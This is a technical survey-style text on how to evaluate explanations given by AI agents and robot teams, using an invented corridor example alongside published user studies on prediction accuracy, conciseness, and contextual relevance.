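Readers find it harder to rely on habit when asked what the agent would do if something changed. In the invented corridor case, an evaluator might ask which robot would have gone first if both batteries had been low. The correct answer is A, by 4 points to 3. A reader of E2 can work this out because the batteries would no longer distinguish the robots and A has the more urgent parcel. A reader of E1 believes B's parcel was more urgent, so she will probably answer B. Asking what would have happened if B's battery had been good is a weaker test, because E2 almost contains the answer. Whenever an explanation says which change would have altered the outcome, the evaluator has to ask about a different change.

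To answer comprehension questions, the explainee restates the explanation or applies it. Her answers show whether she read and remembered it, but a person can repeat that a low battery adds 2 points without being able to say who goes first. Readers of one explanation may also be unable to answer questions based on another. For example, only readers of E3 could say how many points a low battery adds, and a worker in the corridor may never need to know that.

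To test whether an explanation helps people find faults, the evaluator plants a fault and asks them to locate it. Suppose that in the invented warehouse robot A's battery sensor sticks on "good", so A never receives its two extra points. A technician with E3 can add up the scores for a meeting that A should have won and see that something is wrong. A technician who believes E1 would report a fault in the original meeting, where the robots worked properly, because B passed first with the less urgent parcel. The evaluator therefore has to count false alarms as well as faults found. Gyevnar and Towers list prediction tasks under debugging, but someone who has often seen A lose with a low battery may correctly predict that it will lose again without recognising this as a fault.

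If the explainee has to work with the agent, the evaluator can measure what they achieve together. Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring the score, the time taken, and the number of conflicts, such as when two agents attempt the same job or block each other's way. They cite an experiment in which Puri and colleagues measured how well people solved chess puzzles with the help of a program's explanations. However, joint results can improve without any understanding. A skilled partner may complete most of the task itself, and "I am crossing the bridge now" lets a person coordinate with the soldier without knowing why it is crossing. A control group that hears what the agent will do, but not why, would separate the effect of understanding from that of coordination. Time is easy to record but noisy, and a person may answer quickly only because they guessed.

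### Turning better predictions into a number

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. In the invented corridor case, A passes first in 14 of the 36 equally likely combinations of urgency and battery, and B in the other 22. Before hearing any explanation, someone who knows only these totals has an uncertainty of

$$H = -\frac{14}{36}\log_2\frac{14}{36} - \frac{22}{36}\log_2\frac{22}{36} \approx 0.96 \text{ bits}$$

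Now suppose that a perfect reader applies each explanation's rule to all 36 combinations without a slip:

| Prediction | A really passes first | B really passes first |
|---|---|---|
| E1: A first | 9 | 3 |
| E1: B first | 5 | 19 |
| E2: A first | 14 | 1 |
| E2: B first | 0 | 21 |
| E3: A first | 14 | 0 |
| E3: B first | 0 | 22 |

When E1's rule predicts A, the outcome is A in 9 cases out of 12, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. When it predicts B, the outcome is B in 19 cases out of 24, which leaves 0.74 bits. The average over all 36 combinations is

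$$\frac{12}{36}\times 0.81 + \frac{24}{36}\times 0.74 \approx 0.76 \text{ bits}$$

E1 therefore removes 0.96 − 0.76 = 0.20 bits, or 21% of the original uncertainty. E2 removes 0.82 bits (85%), and E3 removes all 0.96 bits.

The calculation assumes that the reader also knows how often each prediction comes true. A reader who simply believes E1 feels no uncertainty but is wrong in 8 of the 36 combinations. Asking readers how sure they are therefore measures this kind of improvement only if the evaluator also checks their predictions. She can ask for a confidence level with each prediction and see whether the confident answers are right more often.

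An explanation can score differently in bits than in accuracy. E1 achieves 43% of the possible improvement in accuracy but removes only 21% of the uncertainty. Bits are particularly useful when a system has many possible outcomes, because they count narrowing twenty possibilities down to two as progress. But a rule that was always wrong would remove all the uncertainty for a reader who knew to reverse it, so it is best to report accuracy too.

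Both figures also depend on what the explainee can see. If a worker in the invented warehouse can read the parcel labels but not the battery levels, she can predict correctly in at most 28 of the 36 combinations, or 78%. E3 would then help her predictions no more than E1 does. Testing her with full information about both robots would overstate how much E3 helps her at work.

### How readers can do worse with the exact explanation

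Actual readers make mistakes. Suppose three groups in the invented corridor case each read one explanation, predicted who would pass first in each of the 36 combinations, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. All the results for actual readers in this table are invented.

| | E1 | E2 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a perfect reader | 78% | 97% | 100% |
| Accuracy of actual readers | 72% | 92% | 80% |
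| Points lost because the rule is wrong | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| Points lost in using the rule | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| Satisfaction | 4.0 or above (4.2) | 4.0 or above (4.0) | 3.1 |

E3 is exact, but its readers predicted worse than readers of E2. To use E3, a person has to remember how the score works, calculate it for both robots, compare the results and apply the tie rule. Eight of the 36 combinations are ties, so a reader who forgot the tie rule and guessed would lose about 11 points. E2 requires no arithmetic. In half of the combinations the reader only has to look at the two batteries, and in the other half they also have to compare the parcels. E2 gives the wrong result in one combination, but its readers lose far fewer points through their own mistakes.

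Separating the two kinds of loss suggests what to fix. Readers of E1 need a different explanation, because they would be wrong 22% of the time even if they applied E1 perfectly. Readers of E3 may only need more time or a display that does the adding. If most of their mistakes are on ties, the tie rule needs clearer wording, and if the mistakes are spread evenly, the arithmetic is probably too much for them. The split between the two kinds of loss is approximate, because a reader who misapplies a false rule will sometimes be right by accident.

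An evaluator relying on the satisfaction scores would have preferred E1, even though its readers made the least accurate predictions. Ratings were similarly misleading in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with plates of food.

### Weighing wrong predictions by their cost

The scoring so far treats all wrong predictions equally. This is crude for an agent with dozens of possible moves, since predicting its second-best move shows more understanding than predicting a terrible one. If nearly everyone misses the exact move, right-or-wrong scores will also be too similar to separate good explanations from bad ones.

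Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025), in *Loss in Value*, tried a measure that Koujalgi and colleagues had proposed:

$$\text{loss in value} = \text{value of the agent's move} - \text{value of the predicted move}$$

In this study, each value was the agent's estimate of a move's chance of winning minus its chance of losing. The researchers used the absolute difference between the two values, so a participant who chose a move that the agent considered equally good lost nothing.

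The agent played an enlarged version of noughts and crosses. Of the 69 participants, 34 saw the original explanations and 35 saw a redesigned version, and each predicted 17 moves over three games. The two groups differed visibly on only one move when predictions were marked right or wrong, but on six when they were scored by loss in value.

The participants' comments helped explain the differences. The redesigned version listed the five moves the agent had rated highest on its last turn, and over a third of the people who saw the list said it was useful. On three of the six moves, the game had changed little, so picking something from the old list was usually a good prediction. On the other three, the game had changed direction and the list was out of date, but people who had seen it still chose moves from it significantly more often than the other group did, reusing old answers instead of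 working out new ones. An average over the whole experiment could have hidden this, because the list helped on some moves and did harm on others.

Hamid and colleagues found the six differences partly by looking at graphs of 17 moves. A more sensitive measure will also pick up more accidental differences. The three moves on which people copied an outdated list are more convincing evidence than the count of six differences, because the researchers checked what people had chosen.

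The measure also scores a prediction only by what matters to the agent. If the loss in the invented corridor case were the difference between the two robots' scores, E1's eight wrong predictions would give a total loss of 10 points. E2's only mistake is on a tie, so its loss would be zero and it would rate as well as E3. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know how the robots set priorities, but it doesn't help a worker who needs to know which robot is about to move.

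### An experiment with teams of robots

In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023) tested explanations of what a whole team can do. In their main example, three robots have learned to fight a fire, remove an obstacle and rescue a victim. A user sees the team's plan and asks why the robots don't do the tasks in another order or with different partners.

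Their program answers in several steps:

1. It records many runs of the team and builds a map of which robots have completed which tasks at each point.
2. It looks for a path through the map that matches the user's plan.
3. If it finds none, it runs the team again from the most promising points, in case the recorded runs missed one.
4. If there is still no match, it takes the task that fails and compares the points at which robots completed that task with the points at which they didn't. The smallest difference becomes the explanation, for example that robot I needs robot III's help to rescue the victim.
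5. It corrects that part of the plan and repeats the process until the plan would work.

In the user study, 88 people received explanations from this program and from an older single-agent method that the researchers had adapted to teams. The order of the two methods was random. Each trial had four questions. Participants read why one plan would fail, then said whether another plan would work, choosing "yes", "no" or "not sure". Correct answers earned a bonus.

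Participants answered 3.1 of the 4 questions correctly with the new explanations and 0.6 with the old ones. The difference is large, but the old method explained only the first failure in a plan and sometimes missed that a task needed two robots. Boggess and colleagues say participants could not answer the sample question correctly without a fact that the old explanation left out. The experiment therefore shows that people can use facts about cooperation once they have them, but not that one way of presenting the same facts is easier to understand than another.

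A score of 0.6 is also lower than the 1.3 that random guessing among the three answers would give on average. Perhaps many people chose "not sure", which would be sensible. Or the incomplete explanations may have convinced them that a bad plan would work, which would be worse than no explanation. A count of each answer would show which happened, and a group without explanations would show how well people score using common sense alone.

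Participants rated the new explanations significantly higher for understanding, satisfaction, detail and helping them to answer. Their ratings of completeness did not differ significantly, although the old explanations failed on completeness. Boggess and colleagues point out that participants didn't know how many failures a plan contained, so they couldn't tell when one was missing.

### Clear models that did not help people decide

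People who understand a system well enough to predict it don't always use it better. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. The models they showed people worked identically and differed only in how many input features they used and whether participants could see how they worked.

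As expected, people who saw a clear model with few features were better at working out what it would predict, but they were no better at following its predictions when that would have helped them. People who could see how the model worked were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra information probably overloaded them.

An evaluator who had used only the prediction task would have recommended the clear model with few features, although the black box might have been a better choice for catching errors. These were single models, so the result may not carry over to teams of agents, but a team gives people even more to read. If warehouse workers have to stop a robot before it does something dangerous, the evaluator should test whether they stop it.

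*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* extended this work to the task of choosing the more accurate model. The simplest explanation method did best, which fits the earlier finding that simplicity helps. But the number of features had no detectable effect, so using fewer features may make a model easier to imitate but not easier to judge.

### Studies that asked people whether they understood

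Many studies of agents ask people whether they understand but never test them. *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) uses an imaginary phone assistant that buys its owner a bus ticket, although she usually walks or cycles home. The assistant is a BDI agent, which chooses actions using beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions. Participants rated how believable, acceptable and comprehensible five explanations were, then ranked them.

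The favourite explanation combined beliefs (no bicycle was available, but money was) with a preference (the bus was quicker than walking, and speed mattered most to the owner). Including a preference multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11, compared with about 2.3 for beliefs and about 1.7 for goals.

People may like preferences in explanations because they help with prediction. An owner who knows that the assistant values speed can work out that it would walk if the buses were slow, which she couldn't do from the two beliefs alone. But a prediction test would also expose a gap in the explanation. It compares the bus only with walking, so the owner can't tell whether the assistant would still have bought the ticket if a bicycle had been available. She could rate the explanation as perfectly comprehensible without noticing this.

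In *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, Winikoff (2026) compared full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation. Participants considered three situations with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone. After removing inattentive and inconsistent responses, he analysed the remaining 104.

Contrastive explanations led to higher reported understanding than full ones in only one of the six situations. Even if no real difference exists, six tests at the usual 5% threshold have roughly a one in four chance of producing at least one such result. The group without explanations did not answer the question about understanding, so the study cannot show whether either kind helped people understand the agents.

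Winikoff asked all three groups whether the agent had done what it should. Explanations had no clear benefit, and in two situations people who had read a full explanation were less confident in the agent than people who had read none. He suggests that explanations that are too long or complex may reduce confidence. Lower confidence is a good result only if the agent acted wrongly, so an experiment in which the agent made some mistakes would be easier to interpret. Winikoff could also easily have asked everyone what the pancake robot would do in a fourth situation.

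An explanation can appear to work on one task but not on another. Winikoff cites an experiment by Omeiza and colleagues on self-driving cars, in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but did make people significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

### When the explainee is a software agent

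An evaluator can test whether a software agent understood an explanation, without having to ask it, by measuring how much the agent's performance improves after it receives the explanation. Woodgate and colleagues propose this test but don't report an experiment with it.

Mayne and colleagues used a version of this test when they measured how much a model's self-explanations helped other models predict its decisions. Those models only had to predict, but an agent with its own job may predict better and still gain nothing, because it would have acted the same way without the explanation.

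To set up the full test in the invented corridor case, suppose that robot A can see B's parcel label and battery light as it approaches. A can take a detour that adds 30 seconds, or go on to the corridor, where it loses 60 seconds if B passes first and nothing otherwise. A newcomer knows only that B passes first in 61% of meetings. It would lose about 37 seconds on average by going on, so it always takes the detour. An experienced robot has met B many times with every combination of label and light, and knows each time which robot will pass first.

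| What robot A relies on | Average delay per meeting |
|---|---|
| Newcomer's knowledge, no explanation | 30.0 seconds |
| E1 | 25.0 seconds |
| E2 | 19.2 seconds |
| E3 | 18.3 seconds |
| Long experience, no explanation | 18.3 seconds |

Even the false explanation, E1, saves the newcomer 5 seconds, but the experienced robot would lose almost 7 if it relied on E1 over its own records. E3 saves the newcomer nearly 12 seconds and the experienced robot nothing. An evaluator therefore has to report how much information the receiving agent already had, since the same message can help or hinder. A software agent can also do the arithmetic in E3 easily, so E2 loses the advantage it had with human readers.

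The test needs some of the same controls as the experiments with people. B could announce who will pass first, which would help A in this meeting but not in later ones. To find out whether A has learned anything more general, the evaluator can stop the messages and test A in new combinations. She should also send some robots a message of the same kind with the wrong content. If they improve as much, the explanation did not cause the improvement.

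Recording the whole team's results is also useful, because better-informed agents can leave everyone worse off, as with the drivers who all learn of another road. In the invented warehouse, A's detours could shorten its own delay but keep blocking a third robot, so that the team made fewer deliveries overall.

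## Measuring whether an explanation is short enough

In the invented corridor case, readers of E3 predicted less accurately than readers of E2, although E3 is exact. E3 gave them more to remember and work out. The conciseness criterion covers this problem. To judge conciseness, an evaluator must measure an explanation's size and check what it conveys, because an explainer can always shorten it by leaving out something the explainee needs.

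### What to count

An evaluator can count the words, causes, rules or input features in an explanation, count the steps a reader takes to use it, or time people as they read it. In the invented corridor case, the counts mostly put E1, E2 and E3 in the same order. The order becomes less clear if the warehouse also posts a list showing which robot passes first for each of the 36 combinations of urgency and battery.

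| | E1 | E2 | E3 | Wall list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 10 | 15 | 37 | 180 or more |
| Causes cited for A's waiting | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 36 |
| Input features | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Steps to predict one meeting | 1 | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 1 |

The wall list has by far the most words and rules, but a worker can use it in one step, by finding the right line. E3 would fit on a label but takes three or four steps.

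The number of rules also depends on the wording. E1 and E2 don't mention ties, so each needed an added tie rule for the fidelity test. Counting those additions changes the totals from 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 3 and 3. Rewording two of E3's rules as "B passes first unless A's score is higher" would combine them into one without changing their meaning.

Measuring conciseness by word count favours jargon. For example, "B's score was higher than A's" is true and has only six words, but it is useless to anyone who has never heard of the scores.

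### Rosenfeld's penalty for size

Rosenfeld turns size into a deduction from performance. His measure R counts the rules in an explanation, and F counts the input features used to produce it. Both use the same penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \times \max(\text{size} - c,\ 0)$$

Here $c$ is the largest size that carries no penalty, and λ is the penalty for each rule or feature above it. In his example λ is 0.005, $c$ is 1 and the explanation has five rules. That is four more than $c$, so the penalty is 0.02, and a model with 99.5% accuracy would score 97.5%. If $c$ were 5, the same explanation would have no penalty.

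Both numbers are arbitrary without a justification, which Rosenfeld leaves to theory and user studies. He suggests that $c$ might be around 7, after the psychologist George Miller's estimate of how many items people can hold in mind. With $c$ at 7, none of the three corridor explanations would have a penalty. The formula also adds the same penalty for the sixtieth rule as for the eighth, and the same for a four-word rule as for one that fills a paragraph.

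For F, Rosenfeld counts a combined feature as one if the intended user understands it as well as an ordinary feature. His example is driving style, which helped researchers describe how people use adaptive cruise control. By this convention, E3 has one feature for a technician used to thinking in scores and two for a newcomer. That seems reasonable, but it means nobody can calculate F without knowing the audience. The penalty may also apply to features that do no harm, since the number of features had no detectable effect in the experiment on choosing the more accurate model.

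### The smallest set of corrections

Some methods for planning agents search for the smallest explanation that achieves a goal set by their designers. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) does this for a robot whose plan surprises someone. The plan is optimal in the robot's model of the task, but the person has a different model and expects something else. The explanation is the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that makes the robot's plan optimal in that model too.

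Their example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, because otherwise it may topple over. It plans to pick up a block, tuck its arm, move, and put the block down. The person expects it to pick up the block, move, and put it down, because she doesn't know three facts:

1. Moving requires a tucked arm.
2. Moving requires a lowered torso.
3. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

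Fact 1 is enough by itself. Once she knows it, she can't think of a better plan than the robot's. Neither of the other facts would work alone, because fact 2 would make her expect the robot to crouch and fact 3 wouldn't explain why it tucks its arm.

However, the explanation can stop working if she later learns fact 2 but not fact 3. She will then expect the robot to tuck its arm and then crouch separately, so its plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define the smallest explanation that remains valid whatever else she learns about the robot. For Fetch, they give facts 2 and 3 as this explanation.

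They tested both kinds of explanation on standard planning problems, creating the "person's" model by randomly deleting parts of the robot's. In a block-stacking task with ten differences between the models, two or three corrections were enough, and an explanation that would last took three to five. In a delivery task with five differences, the program needed four or five corrections, so it could leave out very little.

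Finding the smallest set of corrections can be slow. As the number of differences rose from three to ten, the search time for one block-stacking problem rose from 18 seconds to nearly two hours. A faster, approximate search returned only three corrections for two delivery problems that needed five. An evaluator who looked only at size would have preferred these smaller sets, even though they did not guarantee that the robot's plan would look best.

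No people took part in these tests. The method assumes that the robot knows the person's model and that the person can plan as well as the robot. It also requires every correction to be true, which rules out explanations like E1, however short they are.

The same approach shows why E2 is about the right length for some workers in the invented corridor case. A worker who thinks only urgency matters and can't see the batteries needs to learn that B's battery is low and that a low battery outranks urgency. E2 contains just those two points. A worker who can see B's battery light needs only the second point.

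### The fewest pictures without a crossing

A supervisor who has to approve a plan for many robots wants to know that none of them will collide. One drawing of all the routes doesn't settle this, because two routes may cross at a place that the robots reach at different times. Almagor and Lahijanian (2020), in *Explainable Multi Agent Path Finding*, cut the plan into periods and draw a picture of each, so that no two routes touch within a picture. If $V_i(s,e)$ is the set of places that robot $i$ occupies from time $s$ to time $e$, one picture can cover that period when

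$$V_i(s,e) \cap V_j(s,e) = \varnothing \quad \text{for every pair of robots } i \ne j$$

The size of the explanation is the smallest number of pictures that covers the whole plan.

For an existing plan, a program can find this number in time polynomial in the size of the problem. It follows all the robots until one reaches a place that another has used in the current picture, then starts a new picture. Each cut comes as late as possible, so no other way of cutting the plan can give fewer pictures.

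Finding a new plan that needs few pictures is much harder. Almagor and Lahijanian prove that it is NP-complete even for two robots, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The planner has to track everywhere each robot has been in the current picture as well as where it is now.

In another invented example, two robots go the same way through a corridor ten squares long, each with its own starting and finishing place outside. If one follows directly behind the other, both finish in 12 time steps, but explaining the plan takes 11 pictures because the follower keeps entering squares that the leader has just left. Changing the plan so that the follower waits until the corridor is empty shortens the explanation to two pictures, but the plan then takes 21 steps.

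In Almagor and Lahijanian's tests, saving one picture lengthened the plan from 57 steps to 61 in several cases, but from 46 to 76 on one map of rooms, where the number of pictures fell from two to one. In *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian (2022) developed a faster method that plans one robot at a time and keeps it away from every place the others use during the same picture. With 30 robots on a grid of 33 by 33 squares, it cut the number of pictures from about 24 to 6, but the routes were again longer.

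These longer routes may be worthwhile if a person has to approve every plan. But the experiments measured only pictures and routes and didn't test supervisors, who may take as long to check six crowded pictures as ten clear ones. The pictures also show only that the robots won't collide, so someone who asks why a robot took a long detour needs another explanation.

### Choosing between equally short explanations

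Chakraborti and colleagues prove that there can be several smallest lasting explanations, because different facts can support the same step of a plan. In the Fetch example, facts 1 and 3 make a lasting explanation that is just as short as facts 2 and 3.

One of the two Fetch explanations is still better than the other. A person who knows only facts 2 and 3 might ask why the robot doesn't simply crouch, which would work as well in her model and take no more actions. A person who knows facts 1 and 3 understands why it has to tuck its arm. When explanations are equally short, the evaluator can prefer the one that leaves fewer questions.

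People's preferences are another way to choose between explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) mentions an earlier study in which users preferred some explanations to others that were equivalent in theory. Chakraborti and colleagues count every correction equally but point out that designers could give each one a weight. The search would then find the set with the lowest total weight instead of the fewest corrections. Designers could set the weights by, for example, timing how long people take to understand different corrections.

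Usefulness can also be a reason to choose one explanation over another. In the invented corridor case, A would have gone first if B's battery had been good or if A's had been low. A manager can charge B's battery but would hardly want to drain A's, so the explanation that mentions B's battery is more useful.

### How length affects speed, accuracy and ease

All these methods assume that smaller explanations are easier for people. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested this with rules about which foods or medicines would suit imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to make a recommendation, to check one, or to say whether a change in the alien's situation would affect the answer. The researchers varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10), the length of each line's outcome,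 the number of newly defined concepts, and how often conditions recurred. After each question, participants rated the explanation from 1 (very easy to use) to 5 (very hard).

| Addition to the explanation | Extra time per question | Change in difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds | 0.05 |
| One more term in each outcome | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds | 0.12 |
| One more new concept | about 6 seconds | 0.18 to 0.25 |
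| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds (not significant) | 0.06 to 0.07 (not significant) |

A new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines, so counting lines or words would miss the greatest burden. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept in place than when a separate line defined and named it. In the experiment on length, the kind of question mattered more than length. Questions about a change took 14 to 21 seconds longer than questions asking for a recommendation, while going from two lines to ten added only 8 or 9 seconds.

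The effect of length on time is less certain than it looks in the table. Lage and colleagues write that it was significant only for recipes, but the values in their results are much stronger for medicines, so they may have swapped the two.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had asked participants to put accuracy before speed, so they think any difficulty slowed people down instead. They analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. This probably excluded readers who struggle with rules, and longer explanations might have made those readers less accurate.

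Participants mostly rated explanations as easier when they answered faster. This is encouraging for evaluators who can only use a questionnaire, but Lage and colleagues warn that faster participants effectively earned more per hour, which may have made quick explanations seem better. All the explanations contained everything needed to answer, so the experiment measured the harm from extra length but not the harm from leaving out information to shorten an explanation.

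### The length of language models' explanations

People may mistake an explanation's length for quality. In an experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants saw a language model's answers with explanations of three lengths. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were correct.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's predictions without making their decisions more accurate on average, and that persuasive explanations also made them slower. The experiment varied persuasiveness, not length, so it is only indirect evidence against long explanations.

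*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) found that differences in word count did not predict whether people chose the more sustainable option, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. The paper also warns against statistically controlling for length, because including a reason makes an explanation longer.

An evaluator can separate the effects of length and content by testing three versions of an explanation: a short one, the same one padded with repetition, and one as long as the padded version but with more information. If padding makes readers more confident without improving their predictions, the extra length is misleading them. If the added information improves their predictions and padding doesn't, the information probably justifies the extra length.

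Long explanations can also inflate a model's score on a test of truthfulness. One such test works like the hint test, but inserts a single word into the model's input instead of a hint. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that a model could get a perfect score by repeating its entire input. They therefore ask models for both concise and comprehensive explanations, and also count mentions of inserted words that made no difference.

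Suppose a model's concise explanations mention 40% of the words that changed its answer and 10% of those that didn't, while its comprehensive explanations mention 80% and 50%. The longer explanations include twice as many of the words that mattered but five times as many that didn't. Siegel and colleagues plot the two rates against each other and measure the area under the resulting line, which is 0.71 in this example. A perfect score is 1, and a model that repeated every word would get 0.5, the minimum. Across the 75 models they tested, larger and more capable models scored higher.

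### Asking people whether it was too short or too long

On Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale, users rate whether they agree that an explanation has sufficient detail. A user who disagrees probably wanted more, but one who agrees may have found the length just right or far too long, because too much detail is still sufficient. It is better to ask users separately whether the explanation left out anything they needed and whether it included anything they didn't.

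A single scale from "too short" to "too long" has a different problem. If half the workers find E3 too short and half find it too long, the average is "about right", even though no worker chose that rating. One person can also have both complaints. If a customer asks why robot A's parcels keep arriving late, E3 includes arithmetic she doesn't need but omits how often each robot has to wait.

Explanations can do harm by being too long or too short. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Kulesza and colleagues in which complete explanations were important for building an accurate mental model. They also cite a study by Bussone and colleagues of systems that advise doctors. In that study, very detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much, while short or missing explanations prevented this but reduced trust. People may not notice that they rely too much on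 a system, so their ratings are unlikely to reveal this harm.

An evaluator can check a complaint that an explanation is too long by deleting part of it and repeating the prediction test. Without its last six words, E2 reads "Robot A waited because robot B's battery was low." That is true and one word shorter than E1, but it doesn't help in the 18 combinations where the batteries are alike. Deleting the last 11 words of E3, which report the two scores and the result, would not worsen predictions of new meetings because the rules would remain, but the worker needs those words to see why A waited this time.

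## Measuring whether an explanation fits the question, the asker and the situation

In the invented corridor case, E2 is true, short and easy to use, but it doesn't help a customer who asks why robot A's parcels keep arriving late. It answers a different question. The criterion of contextual relevance covers this failure. It is too broad to score directly, so an evaluator can divide it into five checks:

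1. Does the answer match the type of question?
2. Does it give the difference between what happened and the alternative that the asker had in mind?
3. Does it add to what the asker knows?
4. Does it arrive while she can still use it?
5. Does the explainer have the right to tell her?

### Matching the answer to the question

Two people can run the first check using the question types on the scoresheet by Winikoff and colleagues. One labels each question in the log. The other sees only the replies and labels the type of question each seems to answer. The score is the share of replies whose label matches the question's label. For example, if a worker asks what would have happened if B's battery had been good and hears E2, she has received a "why" answer to a "what if" question. The reply fails the check even if she can work out the rest.

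Evaluations should report results separately for each type of question, because a good average can hide a type that the system handles badly. The user study in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) counted participants' correct predictions for each type of question. Participants predicted better with explanations that covered how the agents' tasks depend on one another than with a baseline that described only each agent's own behaviour.

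The second check is harder, because people often leave out the alternative they have in mind. In the invented corridor case, "Why did robot A wait?" could mean at least three things:

| Alternative in the asker's mind | What the answer has to mention |
|---|---|
| B waiting instead | B's low battery |
| A taking a detour | Why A did not choose the detour |
| A going straight through, as it did yesterday | What has changed since yesterday |

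E2 answers the first question but not the second. It answers the third only if the robots met yesterday with the same parcels and B's battery was good. If B wasn't there yesterday, the answer to the third question is that B is there today.

When a question compares two agents, the evaluator can test the difference cited in the explanation by swapping it between them. If A and B swap batteries, A scores 4 and B scores 1, so A goes first. If they swap parcels instead, A scores 1 and B scores 4, so B still goes first. An explanation for a supervisor who asks why A waited rather than B should therefore cite the batteries.

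If the alternative is unclear, the best reply may be another question. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, tested a GPT-4 agent that helped a person collect keys and reach gems behind locked doors. They compared versions with and without instructions based on Grice's maxims. The agent was supposed to ask for clarification and offer sensible options when a request was ambiguous, impossible or irrelevant. Saad rated the relevance of the replies to 55 requests on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.96 with the maxims and 0.76 without them, and the replies with the maxims were also much shorter.

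The scores come from one rater, who was also an author, and they mix relevance with correctness. When someone asked for "the red keys" and the gem was behind two red doors, the agent without the maxims fetched only one key. Saad and colleagues gave this reply 0 for relevance, although it was on topic but wrong. The agent with the maxims recognised all 13 ambiguous requests, but it also marked 3 of the 20 clear ones as incomplete. The experiment tested replies to requests, not explanations. An evaluator who adapts it for explanations should count both the unclear questions that an explainer answers without asking for clarification and the clear ones for which it asks unnecessarily.

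### Relevance precision and recall

An explanation can answer the right question and still include irrelevant material or leave out something important. Two measures, borrowed from the evaluation of search engines, count these faults separately:

$$\text{relevance precision} = \frac{\text{statements that bear on the question}}{\text{all statements in the explanation}}$$

$$\text{relevance recall} = \frac{\text{needed factors that the explanation includes}}{\text{all needed factors}}$$

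Someone who knows the system should list the needed factors before seeing the explanations. Otherwise she may list whatever her favourite explanation contains. Statements that only repeat the event, such as "robot A waited", do not count.

The supervisor who asks why A waited rather than B needs to know two things: B's battery was low, and a low battery outweighed A's more urgent parcel. E2 contains both and nothing else. E3 contains six statements: two about how the robots calculate their scores, one about which score lets a robot pass first, one about ties and two giving the robots' scores. Five are relevant to her question. The tie rule is irrelevant because the robots did not tie.

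Now suppose the customer asks why A's parcels keep arriving late. The tie rule accounts for the whole gap between the robots, so she needs to know both that B passes first on a tie and that ties occur in 8 of the 36 combinations.

| | E1 | E2 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor: precision | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 5 of 6 |
| Supervisor: recall | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 stated, the other inferable |
| Customer: precision | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 6 |
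| Customer: recall | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

E2 drops from full marks to none although its wording is the same. The customer needs only the tie rule from E3, which is the one statement the supervisor doesn't need. A better answer for the customer would be "When the robots tie, which happens in about two meetings in nine, B always goes first." It would get full marks on both measures.

E1 has perfect precision for the supervisor because the urgency of the parcels is on topic, but its only statement is false. Precision doesn't measure truth, so the evaluator should run the truthfulness tests first.

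Both measures also depend on decisions that the evaluator has to write down. E3 doesn't include the fact that B's battery was low, but the supervisor can work it out from B's score, so the evaluator must decide whether inferences count towards recall. A lenient rater might also say that the customer can't understand a tie without knowing about the scores, which would raise E3's precision for her from 1 of 6 to 4 of 6. Raters who haven't agreed on such cases could easily produce very different results.

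### What the asker already knows

A fact can be relevant to the question without telling the asker anything new. *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (Kraus, Azaria and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an app that asks Bob to share a taxi with Alice. Telling Bob that there are very few taxis at that hour helps if he thinks there are plenty, but he learns nothing from it if he already knows.

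To measure what an explanation adds, the evaluator can ask the same short questions before and after it, and count the needed factors that the asker gets right only afterwards. Like the smallest set of corrections to a person's model, this count depends on what the asker already knew. Familiar facts are still sometimes worth including. In the invented corridor case, a supervisor may have seen B's battery light without connecting it to the order of passing, and mentioning the battery makes that connection.

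### When the reason lies in somebody else's preferences

With one person and one system, the relevant facts are mostly about the system. With several agents, the reason for a decision may be what another person wanted. In the taxi example, the driver drops Alice off first, and Bob is annoyed. Kraus and colleagues list several things that the app could tell him, and the checks help to separate them:

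| Possible reason | Explains the order of stops? | What it reveals about Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Her stop is on his route and adds only 5 minutes | Yes | Roughly where she is going |
| Dropping Bob first would add 15 minutes to her trip | Yes | Something about where she is going |
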